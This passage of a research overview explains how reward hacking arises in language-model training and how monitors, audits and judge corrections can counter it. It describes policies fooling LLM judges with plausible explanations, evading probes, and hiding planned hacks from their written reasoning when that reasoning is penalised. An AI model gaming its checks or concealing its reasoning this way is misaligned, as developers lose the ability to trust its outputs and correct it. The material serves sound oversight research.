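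They then built artificial monitors that took the correct verdict and flipped it at random 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real ones, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. Against the 90% monitor, a hack earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the policy could not improve a hack's odds by writing it differently. The real monitors had weaknesses that the policy could find. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that the kind of error a monitor makes matters more than its error rate.

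The policy fooled the judge mostly by making its hacks look legitimate. The share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and more hacks printed neatly labelled test results. These changes also fooled judges that the policy had never trained against. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three others fell by 30% to 34%, so adding a second judge may give less protection than it appears to.

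The policy evaded probes differently, first by using hacks that the probe already missed, and later through a shift in its internal activity that made the probe miss more. When the researchers dropped flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, this shift didn't occur, though the policy still used the hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Penalty size involves a similar trade-off, since small penalties had no effect on hacking, while with the heaviest ones 40% of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers that satisfied the monitor.

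More capable judges were also harder to fool, even though all the judges had scored about the same before training. Easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs with hacking from 100% to 60%, presumably because honest attempts earned rewards more often. The researchers combined such changes in two further tasks. In a medical chat, the model ended up agreeing with patients' wrong guesses only as often as a model trained without an incentive to agree. When the model wrote biographies, a better judge with a lower threshold stopped it from inventing facts, but a probe barely helped. The probe had detected 68% of the invented facts in its training data but detected only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning.

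All of this comes from one small model, but it suggests a reason why the Qwen team's monitor was harder to game. Even if a policy surrounds a hack with reassuring text, it can't reword the record of a web page it opened.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention a planned hack there. These statements are easy to find, but if training penalises them, a policy can avoid the penalty without giving up hacking. It can stop mentioning its hacks and keep the reward for them.

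In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested penalties based on a model's written reasoning. According to Wong and colleagues, such penalties can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to write reasoning that conceals it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar case in a small training run, separate from any production model, where the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning. Words to do with hacking became 61% less common in that reasoning, while features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run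 where the grader could not see the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

If hacks became 26% more common, as the features associated with them did, the number of hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. Anyone who tracked hacking by counting mentions would have thought it was declining. The model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained useful evidence, though less useful than before.

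Developers who want to use written reasoning to detect hacks therefore have a strong reason to keep it out of the reward and to penalise recorded actions instead. Inoculation prompting needs no penalty, but the model still learns to hack. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues suggesting that even penalising outputs alone can make the reasoning less honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with an ordinary KL penalty that learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the problem. Perhaps the KL penalty kept the reasoning close to what the starting model would have written, while the reward changed what the model did.

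## How should a limited number of expensive checks be spent?

The checks that are hardest to game are often too expensive to run on everything, so developers must choose which outputs to check. An *audit* is an expensive but reliable check of a selected part of a model's output. Developers should select that part at random when they want to measure average quality. When they want to stop a policy from learning bad behaviour during training, auditing the outputs whose undeserved rewards would do the most damage can work much better than random selection.

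### Correcting a cheap judge's average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's 2,000 answers an expert would approve. An LLM judge rates all of them and approves 70%. Experts then rate a random 100 of the answers and approve 60. The judge approved 72 of the same 100. Its approval rate on this sample was 12 percentage points higher than the experts', so the developer subtracts 12 from 70 and estimates that experts would approve 58% of all the answers.

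Statisticians call this a *two-stage* design. With N answers in total, n of which people rate, the estimate is

average judge score on all N + average of (human score − judge score) on the n

The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because a random sample should show the same bias as the whole set. The judge still helps, since it approved 72% of the sample but only 70% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than a typical 100 answers. The estimate is therefore 58%, two points below the experts' 60%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) traces this kind of correction to *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

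Developers commonly collect some expert ratings, show that an LLM judge agrees with them well enough, and then use only the judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the expert ratings at the point when they could be used to correct the result. High agreement also doesn't show that the judge and the experts are rating the same thing.

### How many items do people need to rate?

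Kim gives a formula for the precision of a two-stage estimate, which simplifies to

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

Here n* is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a judge, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's scores can predict. Suppose n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65. More judge ratings hardly help. People must always rate at least 60 items, because the judge's scores cannot predict the other 30% of the variation.

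The best ratio of expensive to cheap ratings also depends on their prices. The variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, has two parts:

V_eval/N + V_cal/n

V_eval is the *evaluation variance*, which shrinks as the judge rates more items. V_cal is the *calibration variance*, which shrinks only as people rate more. In Kim's formula they are proportional to R² and 1 − R². Let a judge rating cost c_J and a human rating c_H. One more judge rating reduces the variance by about V_eval/N², so a dollar spent on the judge reduces it by V_eval/(c_J × N²). A dollar spent on people reduces it by V_cal/(c_H × n²). At the best split these two amounts are equal, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving money from one to the other. Rearranging gives

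n/N = √[(c_J × V_cal) / (c_H × V_eval)]

If the two variances are equal and a judge rating costs a thousandth as much as a human rating, the ratio is √0.001, so people should rate about 3% of the items. The table applies this rule to getting an estimate as precise as 200 human ratings would give, at $5 per human rating and half a cent per judge rating. Using only human ratings would cost $1,000.

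| R² | Share of items people rate | Human ratings | Judge ratings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 182 | 1,917 | $919 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 103 | 3,262 | $532 |
| 0.7 | 2.1% | 63 | 3,038 | $330 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 22 | 2,077 | $120 |

Human ratings cover few of the items but make up most of the cost, about 97% when R² is 0.5. Making the judge free would lower the total in that row only from $532 to $500. Improving the judge's predictions of human ratings saves far more than lowering its price. Developers have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if they overestimate it, they will collect too few human ratings.

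A judge may also be better at some kinds of item than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. People should then rate more of the items that the judge predicts badly. In Kim's example, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the rest. To match 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 of the predictable items and 61 of the others, a total of 94, compared with about 101 at a single sampling rate. This saving is modest, and it reaches only 12.9% even when the R² values are 0.8 and 0.1.

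Keeping the judge's probabilities also helps. If the developer records only a yes or no answer, a comment that the judge rates 51% likely to be hateful looks the same as one it rates 99% likely. Wang and Li had three language models label three collections of text, then used the labels to estimate quantities such as how much hate speech varies between websites. When the estimates were corrected with human labels, using probabilities instead of single answers reduced the error by 3% to 21%, with an improvement in all nine combinations of model and text.

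Their results also show that using a weak judge can make an estimate worse. On hate-speech comments, the simple correction with GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities had a typical error of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the same number of human labels alone. This can happen when a judge's scores are so noisy that the difference between human and judge varies more than the human ratings do. Wang and Li avoided this by first fitting a model that predicts the human labels from the judge's scores. The fitted model can give a poor judge little weight, and with this step all nine combinations did better than human labels alone.

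Using the judge without correction was sometimes even more accurate. On reports of protests, for instance, it was more accurate than the simple correction with every model. But on a collection of news sentences, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities had an error of 16.8 points, which correction reduced to 9.8. A developer with no human labels can't tell whether correction would increase or reduce the error.

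Some developers can choose between several judges that differ in price and random error. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is best to spend the whole budget for each item on the judge whose price multiplied by variance is lowest. Suppose one judge costs 1 cent per score with a variance of 4, and another costs 5 cents with a variance of 0.5. Five scores from the cheap judge cost as much as one from the expensive judge, but their average has a variance of 0.8, so the expensive judge is better value. The proof assumes that every judge is right on average. Repeated scores don't remove a shared bias, so the developer still needs some human ratings to correct it.

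### When an old correction stops working

Human ratings would go further if developers could use the same ones to correct the judge's scores for many different policies. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this with five policies answering 4,961 prompts. Their expensive evaluator was GPT-5, at 16 times the price of the cheap judge, so the experiment shows how well the statistics work but not how well either model agrees with people. (At that price ratio and with equal variances, the square-root rule would have the expensive evaluator score 25% of the items. Landesberg and Narayan include a rule of this kind, which they call the Square Root Law.)

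When GPT-5 labelled only 5% of the answers, the judge's corrected scores put pairs of policies in the right order 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. In 50 repeats of the analysis, the 95% confidence intervals around the judge's uncorrected averages never contained the true value.

The correction came from one policy's answers. It worked for three of the others but overrated the fourth, which the researchers had deliberately made unhelpful, by 0.31 on average. For comparison, the paper's example of a policy's value is 0.72. The unhelpful policy gave a different kind of answer, and the judge made different errors on those answers. Unfamiliar questions did not cause the failure, because all five policies had answered the same prompts.

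Training against a judge can easily produce this failure. Suppose a judge approves 60% of a policy's answers, and experts agree with 90% of those approvals and all of the rejections, so the true rate of good answers is 54%. Training then raises the judge's approval rate to 95%, and applying the old correction gives an estimate of about 86% good answers. But if half of the approved answers use a trick that fools the judge, and the judge's other verdicts are as reliable as before, only about 43% of the answers are good, which is lower than before training even though the corrected score has risen.

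The two-stage design still works if people rate a random sample of the *new* policy's answers. With 100 fresh ratings, about 43 would be approvals, far too few to be consistent with an estimate of 86%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend rating a small sample like this for every policy. If the average difference between the expensive scores and the corrected ones isn't close to zero, the developer should fit a new correction or report no figure. This test checks only the average, so it would miss a judge that overrates some answers and underrates others by the same amount.

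### Looking for rare faults

A small random sample will also probably miss rare faults. If one output in 1,000 contains a new exploit, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The developer would need a sample of about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Developers can reserve expensive checks for the attempts most likely to contain exploits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of a large training run with 147 environments, in which each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. Programs first searched all the records for signs of exploits, such as an agent reading the grader's files. The team then took the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and checked what it did. The team also looked for many attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the policy had found a constant answer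 that always earned some credit.

These attempts are a good place to find exploits, but their average is a poor guide to the other attempts. Developers can use the same ratings to find faults and measure quality. They can favour suspicious outputs, as long as every output has a known chance of selection and they weight each correction by the inverse of that chance. For example, if an output had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, its correction counts ten times.

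A fault found by an expensive check of one attempt can sometimes be used to check many others. *TestJack* (2026) looks for faults in work that has passed a coding benchmark's tests. A full search of every passing attempt found faults in 61 of 805 on SWE-bench Verified and 219 of 751 on SWE-bench Pro. A cheaper version examines a few random attempts at each task, then replays any faults it finds on the remaining attempts at that task. On three other benchmarks, this found 72.4% of the faulty attempts that the full search had found, at 84.6% lower cost, but it found only 40% on the benchmark with the fewest attempts.

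Human experts could use their time in a similar way. A reviewer who notices that one SymPy patch works only for the number 289 can write a test with other numbers, and running that test on every other attempt then takes almost no effort.

### A simple threshold for random audits

During training, an audit can change a reward as well as measure quality. Suppose a policy can't solve a problem, and can either fail honestly or hack the cheap check. Passing the check earns a reward of a, failing it earns b, and a hack that an audit catches earns c. If audits select passing attempts at random with probability p, the average reward for a hack is

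(1 − p) × a + p × c

This is lower than b, the reward for an honest failure, only if

p > (a − b) / (a − c)

With rewards of 3.5 for passing, 0.5 for failing and −2.5 for a caught hack, the threshold is 3/6, so audits must cover more than 50% of passing attempts for hacking to earn less on average than failing honestly. If a caught hack earns the same 0.5 as an honest failure, the threshold is 100%, because hacking earns more on average at any lower audit rate. Lowering the reward for a caught hack to −11.5 reduces the threshold to 20%.

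The threshold is also lower for problems that the policy can sometimes solve. If an honest attempt succeeds half the time, its average reward is halfway between a and b, so with the original three rewards, auditing more than 25% of passes is enough.

This simplified calculation assumes that the auditor never makes a mistake and that every hack is equally likely to be audited. It also assumes that training responds to the average reward, whereas many training methods respond to how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same problem.

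### Auditing where hacks gain the most

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a common training method of this kind. The policy makes a group of attempts at each problem. In the usual version, the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If k of K attempts pass and all the failures have the same reward, each passing attempt has an advantage of

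√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)]

In a group of 16 attempts, a single passing attempt has an advantage of 3.75. If 12 pass, each of those has an advantage of 0.56. A hack therefore receives the strongest reinforcement when almost every other attempt in its group has failed.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide which groups to audit. Its method audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a fixed share of all the passes. Each audit of a low-pass group corrects a larger advantage. It is also more likely to find a hack, perhaps because problems with few passes tend to be hard. In the first five steps of training, 55% to 63% of these audits caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were audited in random order.

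They tested the method in two environments. In the first, based on LeetCode programming problems, the policy can cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests, as in the experiments by Wong and colleagues. In the second, Countdown-Code, the policy has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its solution file. The models had 4 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both started from a point in training when about a quarter of their attempts were hacks, and trained for another 40 steps.

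These were the results for LeetCode, where the rewards were the 3.5 and 0.5 used above:

| Passing attempts audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% |
| A third, each picked at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, in random groups | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | Near zero |
| The 8 groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% |
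| The 8 groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% |

The simple threshold predicts the failure of the random audits, which covered 33% of passes when more than 50% was necessary. Targeted audits succeeded under the same budget rule because the hacks with the most to gain were the most likely to be audited. Targeting also required only about half as many audits in the end, because the budget was a share of the passing attempts and there were fewer of those once the hacks had gone.

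The rows with a reward of 0.5 show why catching a hack isn't enough to discourage it. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, if an audit gives the hacks the failure reward of 0.5, all 16 attempts score the same and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the audit instead gives the hacks −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as their original reward of 3.5 is above it, every advantage changes sign. The hacks go from +1.68 to −1.68 and the honest failures from −0.56 to +0.56, so training pushes the policy away from hacking.

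Random audits also did little to stop attempts from replacing the test function. An attempt can do this and still solve the problem correctly, so an audit that checks only correctness will approve it. By the end of training, 84% to 95% of attempts replaced the function under random group audits, compared with less than 0.4% under targeted ones.

Targeted audits still need a minimum budget. When Li and colleagues audited only 10% of passes, hacking stayed above 40%, but auditing 20% suppressed it. They tried to make up for the smaller budget by giving caught hacks a reward of −11.5. Hacking fell to about 2% but then returned, reaching 44.9% when they continued the run. A harsher penalty can't fully replace more audits because, in a group of 16 attempts, an attempt's advantage can't go below −3.75 however low its reward is.

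In Countdown-Code, targeted audits checked 28% as many attempts as a full audit with the same penalty. Accuracy on new problems differed by at most about two percentage points between the two methods in each of three pairs of runs. Random group audits failed here too, in the one run that tested them. They used 69% more audits than the targeted method, yet half of the attempts late in training were hacks.

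### The case for auditing other groups

According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues (2026) direct audits towards groups with *more* passes. Sakib and colleagues studied a fixed set of recorded attempts at software tasks and did no training. They aimed to estimate, as precisely as possible, the training signal that a full audit would have produced. A group with many passes has many verdicts that an audit might overturn, which is presumably why skipping it adds so much uncertainty. Li and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately accept a biased estimate to remove the strongest rewards for hacking.

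Sakib and colleagues' method corrects this bias by giving audited groups extra weight. If each group has a 28% chance of an audit, the method multiplies the change that an audit makes to a group's advantages by about 3.6 to account for the unaudited groups. On average, the update equals the one from auditing every group, but any single update can be far too large or too small. When Li and colleagues trained with this correction in Countdown-Code, hacking fell to between 0.35% and 2.19%, but accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with targeted audits. In one further run, they kept the correction and gave low-pass groups a higher chance of an audit, which recovered most of the lost accuracy.

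Neither version used the allocation that Sakib and colleagues favour, so the experiments don't test it directly. But they show that training on an estimate that is correct on average can still produce a worse model. When measuring quality, an unbiased estimate is usually worth some extra noise, but in these training runs the noise did more harm than the bias.

Developers may be able to test an audit plan before training with it. Li and colleagues checked all of the starting model's passing attempts on about 1,000 problems, then calculated whether a given plan would push the policy towards or away from hacks overall. This correctly predicted whether hacking would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs. They had recorded their predictions in advance for 16 of the 39, and 13 of these were right. The size of the push was much less informative. One plan scored better than targeted auditing on this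 measure but did worse in training, leaving hacking at 47.8% instead of 31.3%.

### What verifier feedback alone can't fix

All of these methods rely on a source of information other than the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that any guarantee against hacking requires such a source. When the verifier accepts an answer, the policy receives the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so the rest of training goes the same way in both cases. An alarm that uses only what the training run can record, including the prompts, the attempts, the verdicts and the policy's weights at every step, must therefore go off equally often whether or not the accepted answers include hacks.

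Even if we know that some accepted answers are hacks, we can't tell which ones from the record, and logging more data from the same verifier doesn't help. Any adjustment to training based only on the record might therefore reduce hacks if one set of accepted answers is wrong, but would reduce correct answers if the other set is. KL penalties and similar limits use only the policy and the verifier, so they can't guarantee fewer hacks without also reducing correct answers.

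These proofs concern guarantees that hold whatever the correct answers turn out to be, so they don't rule out useful monitors. For example, an LLM judge that flags a hard-coded number in a patch is using knowledge about programming that didn't come from the verifier.

Moya and colleagues then use audits to supply the missing information. Their method finds the change in the policy's weights that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes any part of that change that would alter the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if acceptance keeps rising as before while hacks become rarer, correct answers must become more common. This reasoning relies on the verifier never rejecting a correct answer.

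One test of the correction used a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. Ordinary training led the model to copy the hint. The verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were audited.

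Checking a random quarter was enough in the digit task, while random audits of a third of passes failed on LeetCode. This is probably in part because the hacks in the digit task were all alike, so the policy could learn to avoid them from a few examples. The correction's strength can also be adjusted, whereas Li and colleagues' random audits changed only the rewards of the hacks they caught. The method may be fragile in larger models. When Li and colleagues tried the original version on their 3-billion-parameter model, the policy collapsed within one step, and they had to adapt the method.

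### Would the same rules work for human auditors?

In all of these training experiments, the auditor was a program that ran a problem's real tests, checked some arithmetic or compared digits. The researchers treated its verdicts as correct. Li and colleagues note that they could have afforded to run their auditor on everything, and that they haven't tested an expensive or imperfect one. Applying their results to human experts is therefore an inference.

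Auditing only some attempts could save a lot of money. One Countdown-Code run had a budget of 1,498 audits for 10,240 attempts. At $5 per human judgement, those audits would cost about $7,500, compared with $51,200 for judging every attempt. But human reviewers miss some hacks, and each missed hack keeps its full reward. If an expert catches 70% of the hacks they review, the simple threshold for random audits rises from 50% to about 71%.

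Wrong rejections may be a more serious problem. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about 32% of the original human fixes. Targeted audits focus on groups with few passes, where the only passing attempt may be a rare correct solution to a hard problem. If an expert wrongly rejects that solution and its reward becomes −2.5, its advantage goes from +3.75 to −3.75. Training then discourages the behavior the developer most wants the policy to learn. Experts can often tell an honest mistake from deliberate tampering, so developers might reserve the negative reward for tampering and give other rejected work the ordinary failure reward.

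The policy may also learn to make the kinds of error that auditors miss, a risk Li and colleagues warn about. Developers could keep a random sample of expert ratings out of the reward and use it only to estimate how many accepted answers are good. Preferably, these ratings would come from reviewers whose verdicts the policy never trains on.

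## How does the frequency of evaluation change the risk?

Evaluating more often can mean collecting fresh judgements of the current policy's outputs, checking a training run for signs of problems, or running the same test repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. These have very different effects on the risk of over-optimisation.

### Fresh judgements of the current policy

Human comparisons become less useful as training changes the policy, so *iterated RLHF* repeats the whole pipeline. People compare answers from the latest policy, developers train a new reward model on the comparisons, and the policy then trains against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the method to 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found that their reward models were unreliable among high-scoring answers, where data was scarce.

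Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how much repetition should help. In a single round, the gold score is

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws catch up. Suppose developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k and adds

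(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

to the gold score. Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, the k rounds together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is therefore βd log k. More rounds reduce only the damage that β describes. They don't reduce the random errors that make the early gains smaller than the proxy suggests, because the effect of those errors is part of α.

The table uses invented values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10. The last column subtracts 1 unit of gold score for each round to represent the cost of collecting new judgements.

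| Rounds | Distance per round | Gold score | Gold score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

If each round costs c, the best number of rounds is βd/c, which is five here. Halving the cost would double it to ten.

The table overstates the benefit of repeated rounds, because a developer with only one round wouldn't have to go all the way to d = 10. The single-round curve peaks at a distance of about 2.7, with a gold score of 1.4, so four rounds improve on a single round stopped at its peak by about 4 points, not 7. The four rounds do well because each ends at a distance of 2.5, just before its own peak.

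The formula also can't hold for large k. It predicts a gold score of 33 from a thousand tiny rounds, since the fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero distance. Gao and colleagues say that the result must fail beyond some maximum number of rounds, but that they don't know the maximum. They also assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and found a more modest benefit. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters and compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons, and a policy with 410 million parameters trained for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 (a distance of about 14). By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original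 model in each round kept a positive score even beyond that point. But most of the improvement came by the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though this could be because the last reward model then had four times as much data. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number, so fresh comparisons seem to be more useful than old ones.

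Neither assumption fits this experiment well. Pooling gave the reward model more data in every round, so its flaws did not stay constant. The distances did not accumulate across rounds, because the most reliable design restarted the policy from the original model each time. When each round continued from the previous policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had been over-optimised in the early rounds and couldn't recover. Those rounds were much longer than the optimum given by the formula, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that frequent relabelling won't restore a policy that developers have already over-optimised.

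In both of these studies the gold model is right by definition, but human raters can be wrong. A new round of ratings corrects the reward model where it disagrees with the raters, but not where an answer fools the raters, and it gives the policy another chance to find such answers. GPT-4o became sycophantic even though OpenAI had a constant supply of fresh ratings from ChatGPT users.

### How often to check a training run

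How often developers need to check the policy with a more trustworthy evaluator depends on how suddenly quality can fall.

If d grows by 1 every 100 training steps, the gold score on the table's single-round curve peaks at 1.36 around step 270. A developer who checks every 100 steps and keeps the best version gets 1.35, and one who checks every 200 steps gets 1.31. Halving the number of checks lowers the gold score by only about 3%, because the curve is flat near its peak.

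Sparse checks work much less well against a sudden collapse. Suppose that the policy discovers an exploit at step 410. Some of the models that Jose and Stastny trained were hacking almost every time within 24 steps, and at that speed the policy would be doing the same by about step 434. The check at step 400 would show nothing wrong, and by the time the check at step 500 revealed the exploit, the policy would have been using it for most of the interval. Nothing in the earlier results would have predicted this.

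Published curves can make collapses look gentler than they are. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their policies every 300 steps and averaged the results of eight runs. If each run had collapsed suddenly but at a different distance, the average would still have declined smoothly.

After a collapse, developers can go back to the last version that passed a check, but they lose the computing since then. This gives a rough rule for how far apart checks should be. Suppose a check costs C, a training step costs s, and a collapse begins at any given step with a small probability λ. Checking every T steps costs C/T per step. A collapse wastes about T steps, so the expected loss is λ × s × T per step. The total is lowest when

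T = √(C / (λ × s))

If an audit costs $1,000, a training step costs $100 and training collapses once every 1,000 steps on average, the best interval between audits is 100 steps. If audits cost a quarter as much, the best interval is 50 steps. The rule assumes that an audit always detects a collapse and that the collapse doesn't happen again after the restart. Developers also have to guess the collapse rate, λ, which is hard for exploits that nobody has seen yet.

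The best interval between checks gets shorter as checks get cheaper, so it makes sense to run a cheap monitor on every attempt and expensive audits less often. The Qwen team does much the same.

### Continuing audits in a large run

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a run in which an interval of 100 steps between evaluations would have been far too long. One timeline of the run covers 30 steps, each of which used about 25,000 attempts.

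Before training, the team had a "hack agent" search the training environments for leaked answers and other weaknesses. The team fixed what the agent found and ran it again, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The team still audited records of attempts throughout training, in case the policy discovered shortcuts the hack agent had missed, and used the results to close further loopholes. An AI grader also compared attempts at the same coding task during training, and set an attempt's reward to zero when it confirmed that the attempt depended on a leaked or external answer.

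Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, or fewer than 500 per step, for the whole run. This is reassuring about the kinds of hack the grader can confirm, but the true rate depends on how many it misses. The true rate could be almost 4% if the grader catches half of all hacks, and almost 20% if it catches a tenth.

The figure stayed low throughout, but this is weak evidence that hacking was rare, because the policy could have moved to hacks that the grader misses, as with the Qwen team's monitor. To measure the miss rate, people would have to examine a random sample of the attempts that the grader had cleared. If they found no hacks in 300 such attempts, a hack rate above 1% among cleared attempts would be unlikely.

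Grading on this scale is expensive. Graders of all kinds accounted for 12.7% of the $2.6 million the team spent on reinforcement learning for the larger of Xiaomi's two models, or about $330,000. In a smaller comparison on coding tasks, the team trained one policy with the grader and one without it. The policy without the grader wrote longer and longer attempts and struggled to keep improving its pass rate, while the policy with it was still improving at step 52. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, loosened validation and added speculative code to pass tests. The grader also ranks passing solutions by quality, so these benefits don't come only from catching hacks.

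### Using the same test again and again

A test can become less informative even if nobody trains on it. *Adaptive overfitting* happens when developers use a test's results to decide what to try next, and their choices gradually come to suit that test's particular questions.

The simplest form is choosing the model with the highest score. Suppose ten models are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on a 1,000-question test. By chance, their scores vary with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average about 2.4 points too high. With 100 models, the excess is about 4 points. The excess is smaller for versions of the same model, because they tend to miss the same questions. If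 three-quarters of the variance is common to all ten models, their 2.4-point excess falls to about 1.2 points.

Someone who uses the scores to build a new entry can do much more damage. Suppose the questions have yes or no answers, and a person submits 100 sets of random guesses. They reverse all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then submit the majority answer to each question. This final entry should score about 60%, although its author would still get only 50% on new questions. With 400 sets, it should score about 69%.

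Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that on an ordinary competition leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They propose publishing a new score only when it beats the same team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements however often it submits, so the scores reveal little about individual questions. With a margin of five points, the person in the example would get the same score for nearly every set of guesses and couldn't tell which guesses to reverse.

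Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error grows extremely slowly as the number of submissions increases. Their guarantee covers only the best score so far, and a team can weaken it by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

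*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) addresses the same problem for data analysis in general. It describes a *reusable holdout*, a hidden set of data that analysts can query only through a program. The program evaluates each idea on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with some random noise added, and it stops answering after doing this a fixed number of times. Analysts therefore learn about the hidden data mainly when their training data have misled them. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ideas this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set.

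In practice, people have overfitted to public tests less than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little sign of overfitting in the submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images but ranked in much the same order. The models with the best old scores tended to lose the least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if years of reuse had inflated those scores.

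One likely reason is that most competitors are trying to build better models, and real improvements are often larger than the noise in a test. Limits on submissions also help. Neither reason applies to a training run that uses a test suite as its reward, because the run receives thousands of scores and reinforces whatever raised them.

### The dispute over Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, seems to avoid the problem of a fixed test because visitors enter their own prompts. They read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

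Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that repeated private testing had distorted Arena's rankings. They counted 27 unreleased variants that Meta tested there in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Providers could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

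Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck alone could matter. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs Arena, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the difference between the two copies' scores was within the normal margin of error. In its own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by about 11 points. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, reporting about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants differed.

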